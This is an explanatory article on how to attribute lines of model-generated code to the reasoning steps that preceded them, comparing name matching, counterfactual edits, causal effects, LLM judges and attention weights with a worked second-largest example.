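# Attributing generated code to the reasoning steps that preceded it

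## What does it mean to say that a reasoning step produced a line of code?

Attributing code to reasoning means tracing each part of a program a language model wrote back to the part of the model's earlier reasoning it came from. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. Given a programming task, many current models write a plan, or a longer stretch of reasoning called a chain of thought, before they write the code. Programmers read this reasoning when they review the code, and safety researchers read it for signs of what the model is doing. Both groups rely on links, which are claims, sometimes with a score, that a given piece of reasoning is the source of a given piece of code.

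The reasoning can be far longer than the program. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a correct 12-line solution of 103 tokens. The task was to return the two closest numbers in a list. The complete function appeared in the reasoning 211 tokens before the reasoning ended. A reviewer could trace line 8 of the solution to notes on method, a draft or a revision of a draft, depending on what the reviewer means by "came from".

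### One sequence of tokens

The division into prompt, reasoning and code is a reader's division. For the model all three form a single sequence, and what it computes is the probability of each next token given all the tokens before it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as a chain of conditional probabilities:

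P(t1, …, tn) = P(t1) × P(t2 | t1) × … × P(tn | t1, …, tn−1)

The software generates text by drawing one token from the model's current distribution, appending it to the sequence and running the model again. A token in the fifth line of code can therefore depend on every word of the task and the reasoning, as well as the four lines above it.

Something still has to mark where the reasoning ends. Qwen3 and similar models put a pair of tags around it. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, found that DeepSeek-R1 returns reasoning and answer in separate fields, whereas Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking and QwQ ran the two together in one output. Reasoning can also occur partway through the code. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) trains models to stop and reason at any token position. The definitions below still apply in that case, as long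 as a step precedes the span it is supposed to explain. Planning first and then coding is simpler, and a short plan is often enough. On code-generation tasks, *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) reports that structured plans kept 85–95% of the accuracy of long free-form reasoning with about a tenth of the tokens.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process the sequence in layers. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a learned vector of numbers. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the reasoning model examined in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), has 48 layers, and each layer adds two things to the vector at each position. A feed-forward network computes one from that position's vector alone, and attention heads compute the other by bringing in information from earlier positions. At position i, a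 head gives every position j up to and including i an attention weight a(i, j), and these weights sum to one. The head transforms the vector at each of those positions with a learned matrix, multiplies it by its weight, and adds up the results. With 40 heads in each layer, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B produces 1,920 attention weights for every such pair of positions.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the current position into one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities. Researchers call the intermediate vectors activations. Because every operation is differentiable, they can also compute gradients, which are derivatives that give the rate at which the probability of a chosen token changes when an embedding changes slightly. Ferrando and colleagues describe the gradient as the model's sensitivity to that input.

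Attention heads take information only from the current and earlier positions, so reasoning can influence the code after it but not the reverse. Attention is also the only operation that moves information between positions, so a reasoning step can affect a later token only through attention heads, either directly or through the vectors at positions in between.

### A running example

A small hand-made case helps to keep the definitions apart. The prompt asks for a function that returns the second largest distinct value of a non-empty list `nums`, or `None` if all values are equal. The model writes a plan of three steps:

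- S1: Remove duplicates from `nums` into `unique_vals`.
- S2: If one value is left in `unique_vals`, return `None`.
- S3: Sort `unique_vals` in descending order and return index 1.

It then writes six lines of code:

```
L1  def second_largest(nums):
L2      unique_vals = set(nums)
L3      if len(unique_vals) == 1:
L4          return None
L5      ordered = sorted(unique_vals, reverse=True)
L6      return ordered[1]
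```

For the list [4, 7, 7, 2], the set holds 2, 4 and 7, the sorted list is [7, 4, 2], and the element at index 1, counting from zero, is 4.

Suppose the plan had ended instead with step S3*, which sorts `unique_vals` in ascending order and returns index −2, the second value from the end. Code that follows S3* drops `reverse=True` from L5 and ends L6 with `[-2]`. The same list becomes [2, 4, 7], and the answer is again 4. Both versions solve the task, so the prompt does not determine which one the model writes. A habit from training might determine it. If the model nearly always sorts in descending order, it could write the same L5 without S3. The `None` case differs because it appears in both the prompt and S2. L3 and L4 therefore have two possible sources in the text, and a model with no plan would probably write them anyway.

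Plans and programs do change together in practice. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct solved a scheduling problem from the original prompt and from a copy with character-level noise, such as irregular capitalisation. From the original, the model planned a priority queue and coded one. From the noisy copy, it planned a simulation around a variable called `current_time` and coded that. The altered prompt came before both the plan and the code and could have changed each separately, so the example doesn't establish that the change in the plan caused the change in the code. Swapping S3 for S3* while keeping the prompt the same removes that ambiguity.

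### Cutting the text into steps and spans

A link joins two units, a reasoning step and a code span, so someone has to decide what counts as each. A reasoning step is a sentence or numbered item in the plan or chain of thought. A code span is a token, expression, statement or line of the generated program.

The plan in the example is already divided into steps, but long chains of thought are not, and researchers divide them by different rules. Bogdan and colleagues split at sentences, on the grounds that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. Their 20 traces, all answers to ten difficult mathematics questions, averaged 144 sentences. Huang and colleagues, working on code generation and bug fixing, split at blank lines and then broke up segments of more than about 220 tokens at words such as "Now", "Wait" and "Then". Their main sample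 of 104 traces yielded 3,943 segments, or roughly 38 each. Xue and colleagues instructed six reasoning models to put their work into numbered step tags, and on 100 Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench the models averaged between 5.02 and 8.2 steps per task. These studies used different models and tasks, but the rule for dividing the text surely explains much of the difference in step counts. The tagging instruction also changes what the model writes.

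A segment also doesn't always have one clear purpose. Two of Huang and colleagues' annotators labelled every segment by its main activity, such as choosing a strategy or checking an answer, and they gave the same label 68.6% of the time. If a segment contains both planning and checking, linking a line of code to it doesn't show which activity mattered.

In code, tokens are a poor guide to meaningful units. *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025) explains that byte-pair encoding, a common way of building a vocabulary, often splits long identifiers such as `getUserDetails` into several tokens, and it may well split `unique_vals` too. *TokDrift* (2025) makes the broader point that a model's tokens often differ from the units in the programming language's grammar. This mismatch affected all nine code models it tested on bug fixing, summarisation and translation.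 Whole lines, by contrast, can combine more than one meaningful unit. L5 contains both `reverse=True`, which distinguishes S3 from S3*, and a call to `sorted`, which either step would require, so a single score for the line mixes the two parts.

Once the units are fixed, the result is a table with one row for each step and one column for each span. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, give the general form: an evaluator assigns a score to each pair of source and output unit, and a cut-off turns the scores into a set of attributions. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines one importance score per unit of context for a given response, which amounts to a single column. For the running example, a person comparing the wording might fill in the 18 cells like this:

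| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | | yes | | | | |
| S2 | | | yes | yes | | |
| S3 | | | | | yes | yes |

The column for L1 is empty because the table lists only reasoning steps, and L1's material comes from the prompt, which supplies both `nums` and the phrase "second largest". A method that divides a fixed amount of credit among the rows will attribute L1 to the plan whether or not the plan was its source. Adding a row for the prompt is a simple precaution. Some spans will still have no source in the text. For example, the name `ordered` appears in neither the prompt nor the plan.

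### Correspondence, reading and dependence

The link from S3 to L5 can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The claim that a reasoning step produced a line of code may mean that the two correspond, as the phrase "descending order" and the argument `reverse=True` do when they express the same instruction. Worledge and colleagues call this corroborative attribution, and their tests for it include an exact match, a valid paraphrase and textual entailment, where the output follows logically from the source. They point out that this kind of attribution does not depend on the model, because it would still hold if another model had produced the same output. It would also hold if a person had typed L5 underneath the plan.

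Saying that S3 produced L5 may mean that the model read S3, drawing information from its positions while computing the tokens of L5. This is a claim about what happened inside the model in one run, and attention weights are the obvious evidence for it. But an attention head can read from S3 and add something that barely changes the output probabilities. Bogdan and colleagues, who use attention weights themselves, accept the objection that the weights do not measure causality.

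The claim that S3 produced L5 may instead mean that L5 would have been different if S3 had been different. Worledge and colleagues define contributive attribution in this way for training data, comparing a model with one trained without a given document. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to material in the model's context, such as a news article. If a sentence led to a statement, removing the sentence should make the statement less probable. They tested this with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on question answering and summarisation. To test a reasoning step in the same way, one makes a controlled change to it, called a counterfactual edit, and then rescores the code or has the model generate it again.

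A line's dependence on a reasoning step is always relative to what the step is compared with. Deleting S3 might leave L5 unchanged, if the model uses descending order by default, while replacing S3 with S3* might change L5. Both results would be correct because they involve different comparisons. A report that L5 "depends on S3" is incomplete unless it states whether S3 was deleted or what replaced it.

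Even in ordinary cases, some of these claims can be true while others are false. S2 corresponds closely to L3 and L4, and the model may well read from S2 while writing them. Yet deleting S2 may change nothing, because the prompt also asks for `None`. This is a case of overdetermination, in which several sources each suffice. Dependence can also occur without correspondence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that misinterprets a fact in its context, which leads it to make a statement that no source supports. In the running example, the model might forget `reverse=True` and still write `ordered[1]`. The program would then return the second smallest value, contrary to S3, but the words "index 1" in S3 could easily be the origin of the bug. Someone debugging the program needs to find that link, and comparing the meanings of the step and the code would miss it.

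A link is spurious if a method reports it but the step did not influence the span in the sense claimed. "S2 is the source of L4" may therefore be a sound observation that the two texts match, but a spurious link when someone uses it to predict the effect of deleting S2.

### Target score, total effect and direct effect

Measuring dependence requires a quantity that can move. The target score is the log-probability that the model assigns to a fixed code span, given everything before it:

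target score = sum, over the tokens of the span, of log P(token | prompt, reasoning, all earlier code)

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the same conditional probability to attribute a selected statement rather than a whole response. Taking logarithms turns a ratio of probabilities into a difference. If swapping S3 for S3* lowers the probability of the token `1` in L6 from 0.9 to 0.3 and doesn't change the probabilities of the other tokens, the target score of L6 falls by log 3, or about 1.1. Most of L6 contributes little to such changes, because syntax and L5 make `return`, `ordered` and the brackets almost certain. *LIFT* (2025) similarly scores a single reasoning step by taking the log-probability of the final answer after the original reasoning and subtracting its log-probability after the same reasoning with that step modified. Its replacement statements come from arithmetic and Wikidata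 facts, not from programs.

The size of the difference depends on what else is allowed to change along with the step. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis. Pregnancy also promotes thrombosis, so the pill may raise the risk directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy. A randomised trial would measure the pill's total effect, which includes all the ways it changes the risk. The pill's direct effect is its effect when intermediate variables, such as pregnancy, are held fixed.

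The total effect of a reasoning step on a span of code is its influence by all routes, including through later reasoning and earlier code. The direct effect is the influence that does not pass through other generated text. To measure the total effect of S3 on L6, one replaces S3 with S3* and lets the model write everything that follows. L5 then probably becomes an ascending sort, and L6 ends in `[-2]`. To measure the direct effect, one makes the same replacement but keeps L5 as the model first wrote it, with `reverse=True`, and checks the target score of `return ordered[1]`. That score may hardly fall, because a competent model can infer from L5 that the list runs from largest to smallest. The total effect of S3 on L6 would then be large and the direct effect small.

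This definition fixes only the wording of the intermediate text. The activations at those positions still change, because the model computes them from a sequence that now contains S3*. A direct effect in this sense can therefore still pass from S3 to L6 through the activations at L5.

The direct effect also depends on the value at which the intermediate text is fixed. Pearl distinguishes a natural direct effect, which keeps the intermediate variable at its value before the change, from a controlled direct effect, which sets it to a value the experimenter chooses. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no natural direct effect, because aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero, but it has a controlled direct effect if the patient is given aspirin throughout. Similarly, if L5 is set to `ordered = arrange(unique_vals)`,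 where the helper function's sorting order is not visible, S3 becomes the only guide to the right index in L6 and may have a considerable direct effect on that line. Keeping L5 as the model wrote it gives the natural direct effect, which suits a question about one particular program.

Bogdan and colleagues measured both total and direct effects between sentences of mathematical reasoning. To measure the total effect, they had the model regenerate a sentence and everything after it many times, and recorded which later sentences still appeared. To measure the direct effect, they kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence and recorded how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The two sets of scores agreed only loosely, with a mean rank correlation of 0.20 across 20 traces, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues regard this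 as substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the measures capture partly different things, but it is too low for one measure to substitute for the other.

### What each method needs

Methods for finding links differ in how much access to the model they require. Some use only the text, some need repeated queries, and others need the model's learned parameters.

| Method | Access | Claim it bears on |
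|---|---|---|
| Matching names and phrases in plan and code | Text only | Correspondence |
| Counterfactual edit, then generating the code again | Repeated queries, with control over the reasoning | Dependence |
| Counterfactual edit, then rescoring the original code | The same, plus token log-probabilities | Dependence |
| Attention weights | Model weights | Reading |
| Gradient attribution: the derivative of the target score with respect to each input token's embedding | Model weights | Dependence, for very small changes |
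| Activation patching: replacing an internal activation with its value from a run on a different input | Model weights | Dependence on particular activations |
| Attribution patching: a gradient-based estimate of what activation patching would find | Model weights | The same, approximately |

A user who has only a transcript can show that a reasoning step corresponds to a line of code, but not that it produced the line. If the provider shows a summary in place of the reasoning, the correspondence is with the summary. Rescoring requires the probability of each token, and Liu and colleagues left GPT-4 and GPT-5 out of their token-level analysis because, they report, the interfaces do not expose those probabilities. A user who can insert an edited plan can still generate the code again, but this takes many runs. Bogdan and colleagues drew 100 continuations at each sentence, so testing every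 sentence in a trace of average length takes about 14,400. A single pass through the model gives the attention weights for the same trace.

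## What does a variable name shared by the plan and the code show?

The name `unique_vals` appears in S1 of the plan for `second_largest` and in L2 of the code. A reviewer who notices this will probably conclude that L2 came from S1. A short script can compare the names in every step with those in every line.

### The matching procedure

For Python code, the script would do the following:

1. Parse the program into a syntax tree and collect the identifiers on each line. *CodeCrash* (2025), which tests whether models can predict a program's output, collects variable names in this way from assignments and `for` loops, and function and parameter names from function definitions. Built-in functions such as `len` are too common to be useful, so the script ignores them.
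2. Split compound names at underscores and capital letters, so that `unique_vals` also yields "unique" and "vals".
3. Search each reasoning step for the names and their parts.
4. Give rare names more weight than common ones. A standard weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of steps and n is the number of steps that contain the name.
5. For each code span, add up the weights of the names it shares with each step, and assign the span to the step with the highest total.

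In the running example, N is 3. The name `nums` occurs only in S1, so its weight is log(3/1), or about 1.10. Splitting the names into parts changes nothing here, because no step contains those parts on their own.

| Line | Names | S1 | S2 | S3 | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | `second_largest`, `nums` | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | S1 |
| L2 | `unique_vals`, `nums` | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | S1 |
| L3 | `unique_vals` | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
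| L4 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| L5 | `ordered`, `unique_vals` | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| L6 | `ordered` | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

A person comparing the wording found five links. The script finds one of them, from S1 to L2, and adds a false one from S1 to L1. It doesn't link L5 to any step because `unique_vals` occurs in all three steps and therefore has a weight of log(3/3) = 0. A simple count of shared names would produce a three-way tie. Smoothing the weight to log(1 + 3/3), or about 0.69, gives L5 a nonzero score, but the three steps still tie. The script also misses L6 because its only variable name, `ordered`, appears in no step, although S3 describes exactly that line.

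Small adjustments help, but their effect depends on the plan's wording. If the script also reduces words to their stems, `ordered` becomes "order" and matches the phrase "descending order", which links L5 and L6 to S3. If the plan had said "from largest to smallest" instead, that match would disappear, and the word "largest" would link S3 to the function name in L1. The weights are more useful when the reasoning is longer. In a trace of 38 segments, a name that occurs in three of them has a weight of log(38/3), or about 2.5, but those three segments may still tie.

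### What the score measures

The score measures only textual correspondence, which a plan written after the code would show just as well. Shared vocabulary still has some predictive value. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) tested four open code models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: OpenCoder, DeepCoder and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The models wrote C++ functions from public requirements documents and explained each function in a few reasoning steps before the code. Reasoning counted as mentioning a check if it contained a term from a word list, such as "validate" or "null", and a function counted as containing a check if it matched one of a set of code patterns. When the prompt asked for secure code, 49.9% of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check contained a recognised one, compared with 16.7% of those whose reasoning mentioned none.

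So the patterns found no check in half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned one. In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B had to validate the HTML of a website. Its reasoning described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and named libraries for both, but the function body contained only comments and `return true`. Mahmud and colleagues did not verify this measure by hand, and it records only whether a function contains some check. The 49.9% may include functions whose check is unrelated to the one in the reasoning, and the other half may include functions with checks written in a form that the patterns did not cover.

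### False links

The false link from S1 to L1 arises because the plan and the code both took `nums` from the prompt. Many benchmark tasks make this error likely. The BigCodeBench tasks that Xue and colleagues used prescribe the imports and the function signature. One of them asks for a file search with the parameters `pattern`, `directory` and `extensions`, and all three words recur in the model's reasoning. A matcher would link those steps to any line that uses the parameters. Excluding every name in the prompt would prevent such links, but it would also remove correct ones, such as the link from S1 to L2, which depends entirely on `nums`.

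Conventional names such as `result` and `i` match because they are common in the code that models learn from. Weighting names by their rarity within the plan doesn't help, because `result` gets the highest possible weight if it occurs in only one of three steps. Rarity across a large collection of unrelated programs is a better guide. If `result` occurs in 400 of 1,000 programs and `unique_vals` in 2, their weights are about 0.9 and 6.2. Matching the code against plans for other tasks also gives an estimate of how often names coincide by chance.

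Ordinary words cause the same trouble. Mahmud and colleagues' first keyword lists contained generic terms such as "ensure" and "safe". In a sample of 150 reasoning steps, the list for preventive measures flagged 18, and each of two annotators accepted only 2 of them.

Draft code inside the reasoning distorts the scores in a different way. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025), whose examples include traces from QwQ-32B, found that about 90% of traces included a phase of writing the implementation. A draft shares nearly every name with the final program, so it scores higher than the sentence in which the model chose its method. In the Qwen3-32B run with 7,430 tokens of reasoning, a matcher would probably link all 12 lines to the draft near the end and none to the earlier notes. Those links may be correct about copying, but they are spurious as evidence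 of where the algorithm came from. One remedy is to treat the draft as code, link the final program to it, and then look for the draft's sources in the prose before it.

A variable name can also stay the same while the logic changes. If the model wrote L2 as `unique_vals = list(nums)`, the duplicates would remain, and for the list [4, 7, 7, 2] the program would return 7 instead of 4. The matcher would still give L2 its full score for S1. The scores also don't separate S3 from S3*, because both steps share the same names with the code. If the plan contained S3* and the model ignored it and sorted in descending order, the table above would be the same.

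### Missed links

Name matching misses a link when the plan and the code use different words for the same thing. A plan may describe a lookup table that the code defines as `seen = {}`, or a model may rename a variable between the plan and the program. It also misses links when the logic has no name. The words "index 1" in S3 correspond to `[1]` in L6, and L4 contains no identifier. Matching constants as well would recover the link from S2 to L4 through `None`, but `None`, `0` and `1` are so common in Python that this would add many false links in longer programs.

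Many reasoning steps contain nothing to match against the code. Mahmud and colleagues found a concrete code reference, such as a function call or a name in the style of `unique_vals`, in 46.5% of steps under a general prompt and only 38.2% under the prompt for secure code. Even after revision, their keyword lists found only 39% and 35% of the steps that the two annotators marked as being about security. When the lists flagged a step, one annotator agreed 79% of the time and the other 89%, although Mahmud and colleagues call these figures optimistic because they had revised the lists after seeing the annotations. If word matching between plans and code behaves similarly, a missing match is much weaker evidence than a match.

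### The renaming test

A match on `unique_vals` doesn't show whether the model copied the name from the plan or would have chosen it anyway. In the renaming test, the experimenter changes `unique_vals` to `pool` in all three steps of the plan, keeps the prompt the same, and has the model generate the code several times from each version. If the programs now use `pool`, the name in the code depended on the name in the plan. This small counterfactual edit supports a causal claim that matching can't.

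The renaming test works best for names that are not in the prompt, since renaming `nums` in S1 would only make the plan conflict with the prompt. The first use of a name in the code is the most informative because once L2 has defined `pool`, L3 and L5 must use the same name or the program will fail. Renaming the variable in the plan then has a large total effect on L5, but its direct effect, with L2 held fixed, may be close to zero.

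Even a clear result shows only that the model copied the name. The edit leaves the instructions unchanged, so the new programs should still remove duplicates and sort in descending order whether the model follows the plan or solves the task from habit and copies only the name. To test whether the algorithm came from the plan, the experiment has to change the algorithm and keep the names, as in the swap of S3 for S3*. A failed renaming test doesn't show where the algorithm came from either, because a model could write `unique_vals` out of habit and still take the sorting direction from S3.

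There is some evidence that models represent a variable's purpose separately from its name. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) used classifiers on internal activations to identify the role a variable plays in a program, such as stepping through a sequence. Giving the variables neutral names lowered the classifiers' AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 0.88. A comparison measure that relied on the name's spelling fell from 0.602 to 0.492, no better than chance.

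But names can influence the algorithm too, so the choice of replacement matters. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied this in code given to models as input, not in plans. Their framework, Face/Off, consistently renames a program's local identifiers without changing its behavior. They compared the original names with neutral placeholders such as `var0` and with misleading names from an unrelated program. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed partly written functions from the HumanEval benchmark without seeing the task descriptions. Misleading names reduced the share of functions that passed their tests by 17% to 34% relative to the original names. With placeholders, the change ranged from a 6% fall to a 4% rise.

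In one example, a function began by computing the mean of a list, as a step toward its mean absolute deviation. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo continued by counting even and odd numbers and returning the difference. With placeholder names, it completed the original calculation correctly. The model followed the name instead of the surrounding logic here, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

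Names had much less influence where the code itself determined the answer. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the types of 317 variables, where the surrounding code was enough to determine each type. Renaming the variables changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models in these experiments are fairly old, and newer ones may rely on names less.

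The renaming test needs a neutral replacement name. Changing `unique_vals` to `sorted_vals` might lead the model to leave out the sort in L5, and the experimenter would have accidentally changed the algorithm.

### Matching by meaning

Comparing meanings can recover links that name matching misses. An embedding model converts each reasoning step or line of code into a vector. The score for a pair is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The technique also works on individual names. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025) used BERT, an older language model, to compare the variable names a model wrote with those in the original Python code. Such a comparison could rate `distinct` as similar to `unique_vals`, a link that exact matching would miss.

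Embeddings remain sensitive to names, however. Shen and colleagues had CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and Text-embedding-3 retrieve functions that matched a description. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right function always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. All three models scored above 91 with the original names and between 37 and 47 with misleading ones, even though the functions still did the same thing. Embeddings may also struggle with small but decisive differences. S3 and S3* share most of their words, so their vectors are probably close.

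A language model judge can compare the logic of the plan and the code more directly. For maths problems, *Scaling Code-Assisted Chain-of-Thoughts and Instructions for Model Reasoning* (2025) prompts a model with a written solution and a program, and asks for a one-word answer on whether their logic is consistent.

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed check to collect examples of good and bad reasoning in which the code really followed the reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote 50 solutions, each with its reasoning, for every problem taken from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o then judged whether the reasoning was sound and whether the code implemented it, and Fan and colleagues discarded the solutions whose code did not implement the reasoning. Two of the researchers inspected the rest by hand, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.769,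 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The final benchmark has 219 pairs of good and bad reasoning.

In a separate analysis of 44,000 solutions by the same Qwen model, a smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini, classified about a quarter as inconsistent with their reasoning. Its verdicts matched human labels in 91 of the 100 cases Fan and colleagues checked. But of the 11,509 solutions it rated as having flawless reasoning and a consistent implementation, 8,376 (73%) failed their tests. Fan and colleagues point out that a sound plan can fail over a detail such as a missing import, but that seems unlikely to explain so many failures. The judge probably missed many flaws in the reasoning, or many places where the code departed from it.

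These verdicts cover a whole solution, but links require a verdict on each pair of step and span. The running example would need 18 verdicts, and a trace of 38 segments followed by 12 lines of code would need 456. Misleading names can also affect the verdicts. When Shen and colleagues asked models which of two descriptions fitted a function, misleading names lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 93% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The other three models fell from about 99% to between 73% and 79%.

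Replacing the names with placeholders before consulting the judge removes the misleading cue, but it also removes useful information. In a version of the task with one description and a yes-or-no answer, placeholders reduced the four models' accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points, nearly all because the models rejected correct descriptions. A judge that sees only placeholders may therefore miss true links.

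Human readers can look for disagreements between a plan and what follows it. In a study by Xue and colleagues, 21 graduate students with a computer science background rated the reasoning of six models on 100 BigCodeBench tasks. The resulting classification includes the claim–implementation mismatch, in which a model states one approach and then carries out another in later steps. This mismatch is one of a group of logical faults that occurred in 7.5% of the 600 cases, so it affected at most that share.

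The annotators rated the reasoning steps and not the final code, so the 7.5% does not measure how often programs depart from their plans. In Xue and colleagues' example of a mismatch, a plot of two data series needed red dashed lines to mark the values they share. The reasoning called for vertical lines, but the values ran up the vertical axis, so the lines should have been horizontal. If the program drew vertical lines as planned, the code would match the plan even though the plan conflicts with the task.

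## What do attention weights from code to reasoning show?

Names and meanings in the code can match those in the plan whether or not the model used the plan to write it. Attention weights are more direct evidence of use because they come from the run that produced the code. They are good evidence that the model read a step, but weaker evidence that the code depended on it. Combining thousands of weights into one score also introduces errors.

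### From weights to a score

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the formula behind these weights. At each position, a head multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which is the vector that the head weights and adds up. The weight that position i gives to position j depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j:

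a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / sum, over all m ≤ i, of exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key, which was 64 in the original model. Dot products tend to grow with d, and dividing by √d stops the softmax from putting almost all the weight on one position.

Attention weights are relative, so the weight on a reasoning step depends partly on what else is in the text. If only two positions are available and their scaled dot products are 3 and 1, they get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third position whose scaled dot product is also 3 lowers the first weight to 0.47, although the first position has not changed.

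To score a step against a code span, an analyst chooses some layers and heads and combines the weights between the two sets of tokens. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, sum over the tokens of the source and average over the tokens of the output. For a step S, a span C of |C| tokens and one head, this gives:

score(S, C) = (1/|C|) × sum, over tokens t in C and j in S, of a(t − 1, j)

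The index is t − 1 because the model predicts each token from the vector at the position before it. Summing the weights favours long steps. If every token of the plan gets a weight of 0.01, a step of 14 tokens scores 0.14 and a step of 8 tokens scores 0.08. Bogdan and colleagues instead average over the tokens on both sides, which removes that advantage but dilutes the weight on a single important word. A weight of 0.3 on "descending" would add only about 0.02 to the score of a 14-token step.

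The weights also depend on which layers are examined. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a transformer that translated German into English. The model had just written "a" and was about to write "student". Heads in the earlier layers focused on "ein" ("a"), while heads in the later layers focused on "Schüler" ("student"). If code models behave the same way, the early-layer weights just before `reverse` in L5 mostly concern the comma before it.

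### One head among many

Averaging over heads can hide a real link. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, and just before `reverse` one of them puts 0.9 of its weight on "descending" in S3, while the other 31 put none there and 0.05 each on `unique_vals` in S1. The mean weight is 0.9/32, or about 0.028, on "descending" and about 0.048 on `unique_vals`, so S1 outranks S3. Averaging over the tokens in a line weakens the link further. If L5 has 12 tokens and the head attends to "descending" only before `reverse`, the word contributes about 0.002 to the score.

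Taking the maximum over heads would preserve the 0.9. But R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 heads, so some head probably gives a high weight to almost any token in the plan, and the maximum would then indicate links everywhere. Choosing a few heads in advance avoids both problems only if there is a sound way to choose them.

### Where a head read and what it took

Even a well-chosen head's attention weights show only which positions it draws from, not what information it takes from them. At the start of the first layer, the vector at "descending" represents little more than that token. Each later layer computes its queries, keys and values from the previous layer's output. By the thirtieth layer, the vector has passed through 29 layers of attention and may contain information from S1, S2 and the prompt. A head in that layer that puts 0.9 of its weight on "descending" could be picking up the instruction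 to remove duplicates.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and overlook a step that did influence the code. If information from S3 reaches L6 through the positions of L5, the weights from L6 to S3 may be close to zero even though S3 determined the index.

Weights can also stay nearly the same when the outcome changes. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model was told to answer a question without using a particular word, but it sometimes used the word anyway. In the high-pressure group of cases, where most failures occurred, the word's appearance in the instruction got an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" got 0.006 either way. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal, not a direct indicator of what information the model uses. However, these figures are averages over heads and layers, which could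 hide a difference in a few heads.

### False links from attention

The first token of a text attracts far more attention than its content can explain. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) measured this in GPT2-Medium on text from the C4 dataset. The first token received 52% of all attention and had the highest weight in 76% of head-position pairs. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep the model from mixing information between positions too much. An older hypothesis is that sinks arise because a head's weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant to that head.

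The sink's effect on a link depends on how the analyst handles the prompt. The first token normally belongs to the prompt, so a table with a row for the prompt will show it as the main source of every line. If the analyst runs the plan and code without the prompt, the first token of S1 becomes the sink, and S1 appears to be the source of everything. If the analyst keeps the prompt in the text but leaves it out of the table, the steps might get 0.004, 0.003 and 0.003, and rescaling these to 40%, 30% and 30% makes a trivial difference look meaningful.

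Sink strength also varies by layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B the weight on the first token is low in the earliest layers and jumps around layer 2. An average over all layers therefore mostly reflects layers with a strong sink.

Delimiters can act as sinks too. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that language tags and punctuation attract high weights wherever they appear in NLLB-200, a translation model. It recommends filtering out such tokens before any analysis that uses attention weights. Plans contain many delimiters, such as step numbers, colons, line breaks, and the tag that closes the reasoning. S2 has a comma that S1 and S3 lack, which could raise its score for every line of code. Filtering could discard a step's content, because later layers may have gathered it at the final full stop.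 *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) adds that similar-looking sinks can come from different computations, and proposes a practical way to distinguish them.

Nearby text also gets extra weight. Bogdan and colleagues note that a sentence tends to receive more attention from a sentence 10 places later than from one 20 places later. S3 is the last step before the code, so it may receive more attention than S1 even from L2, which implements S1. Reordering the steps and measuring again would help separate the effect of position from that of content, although the model might process a reordered plan differently.

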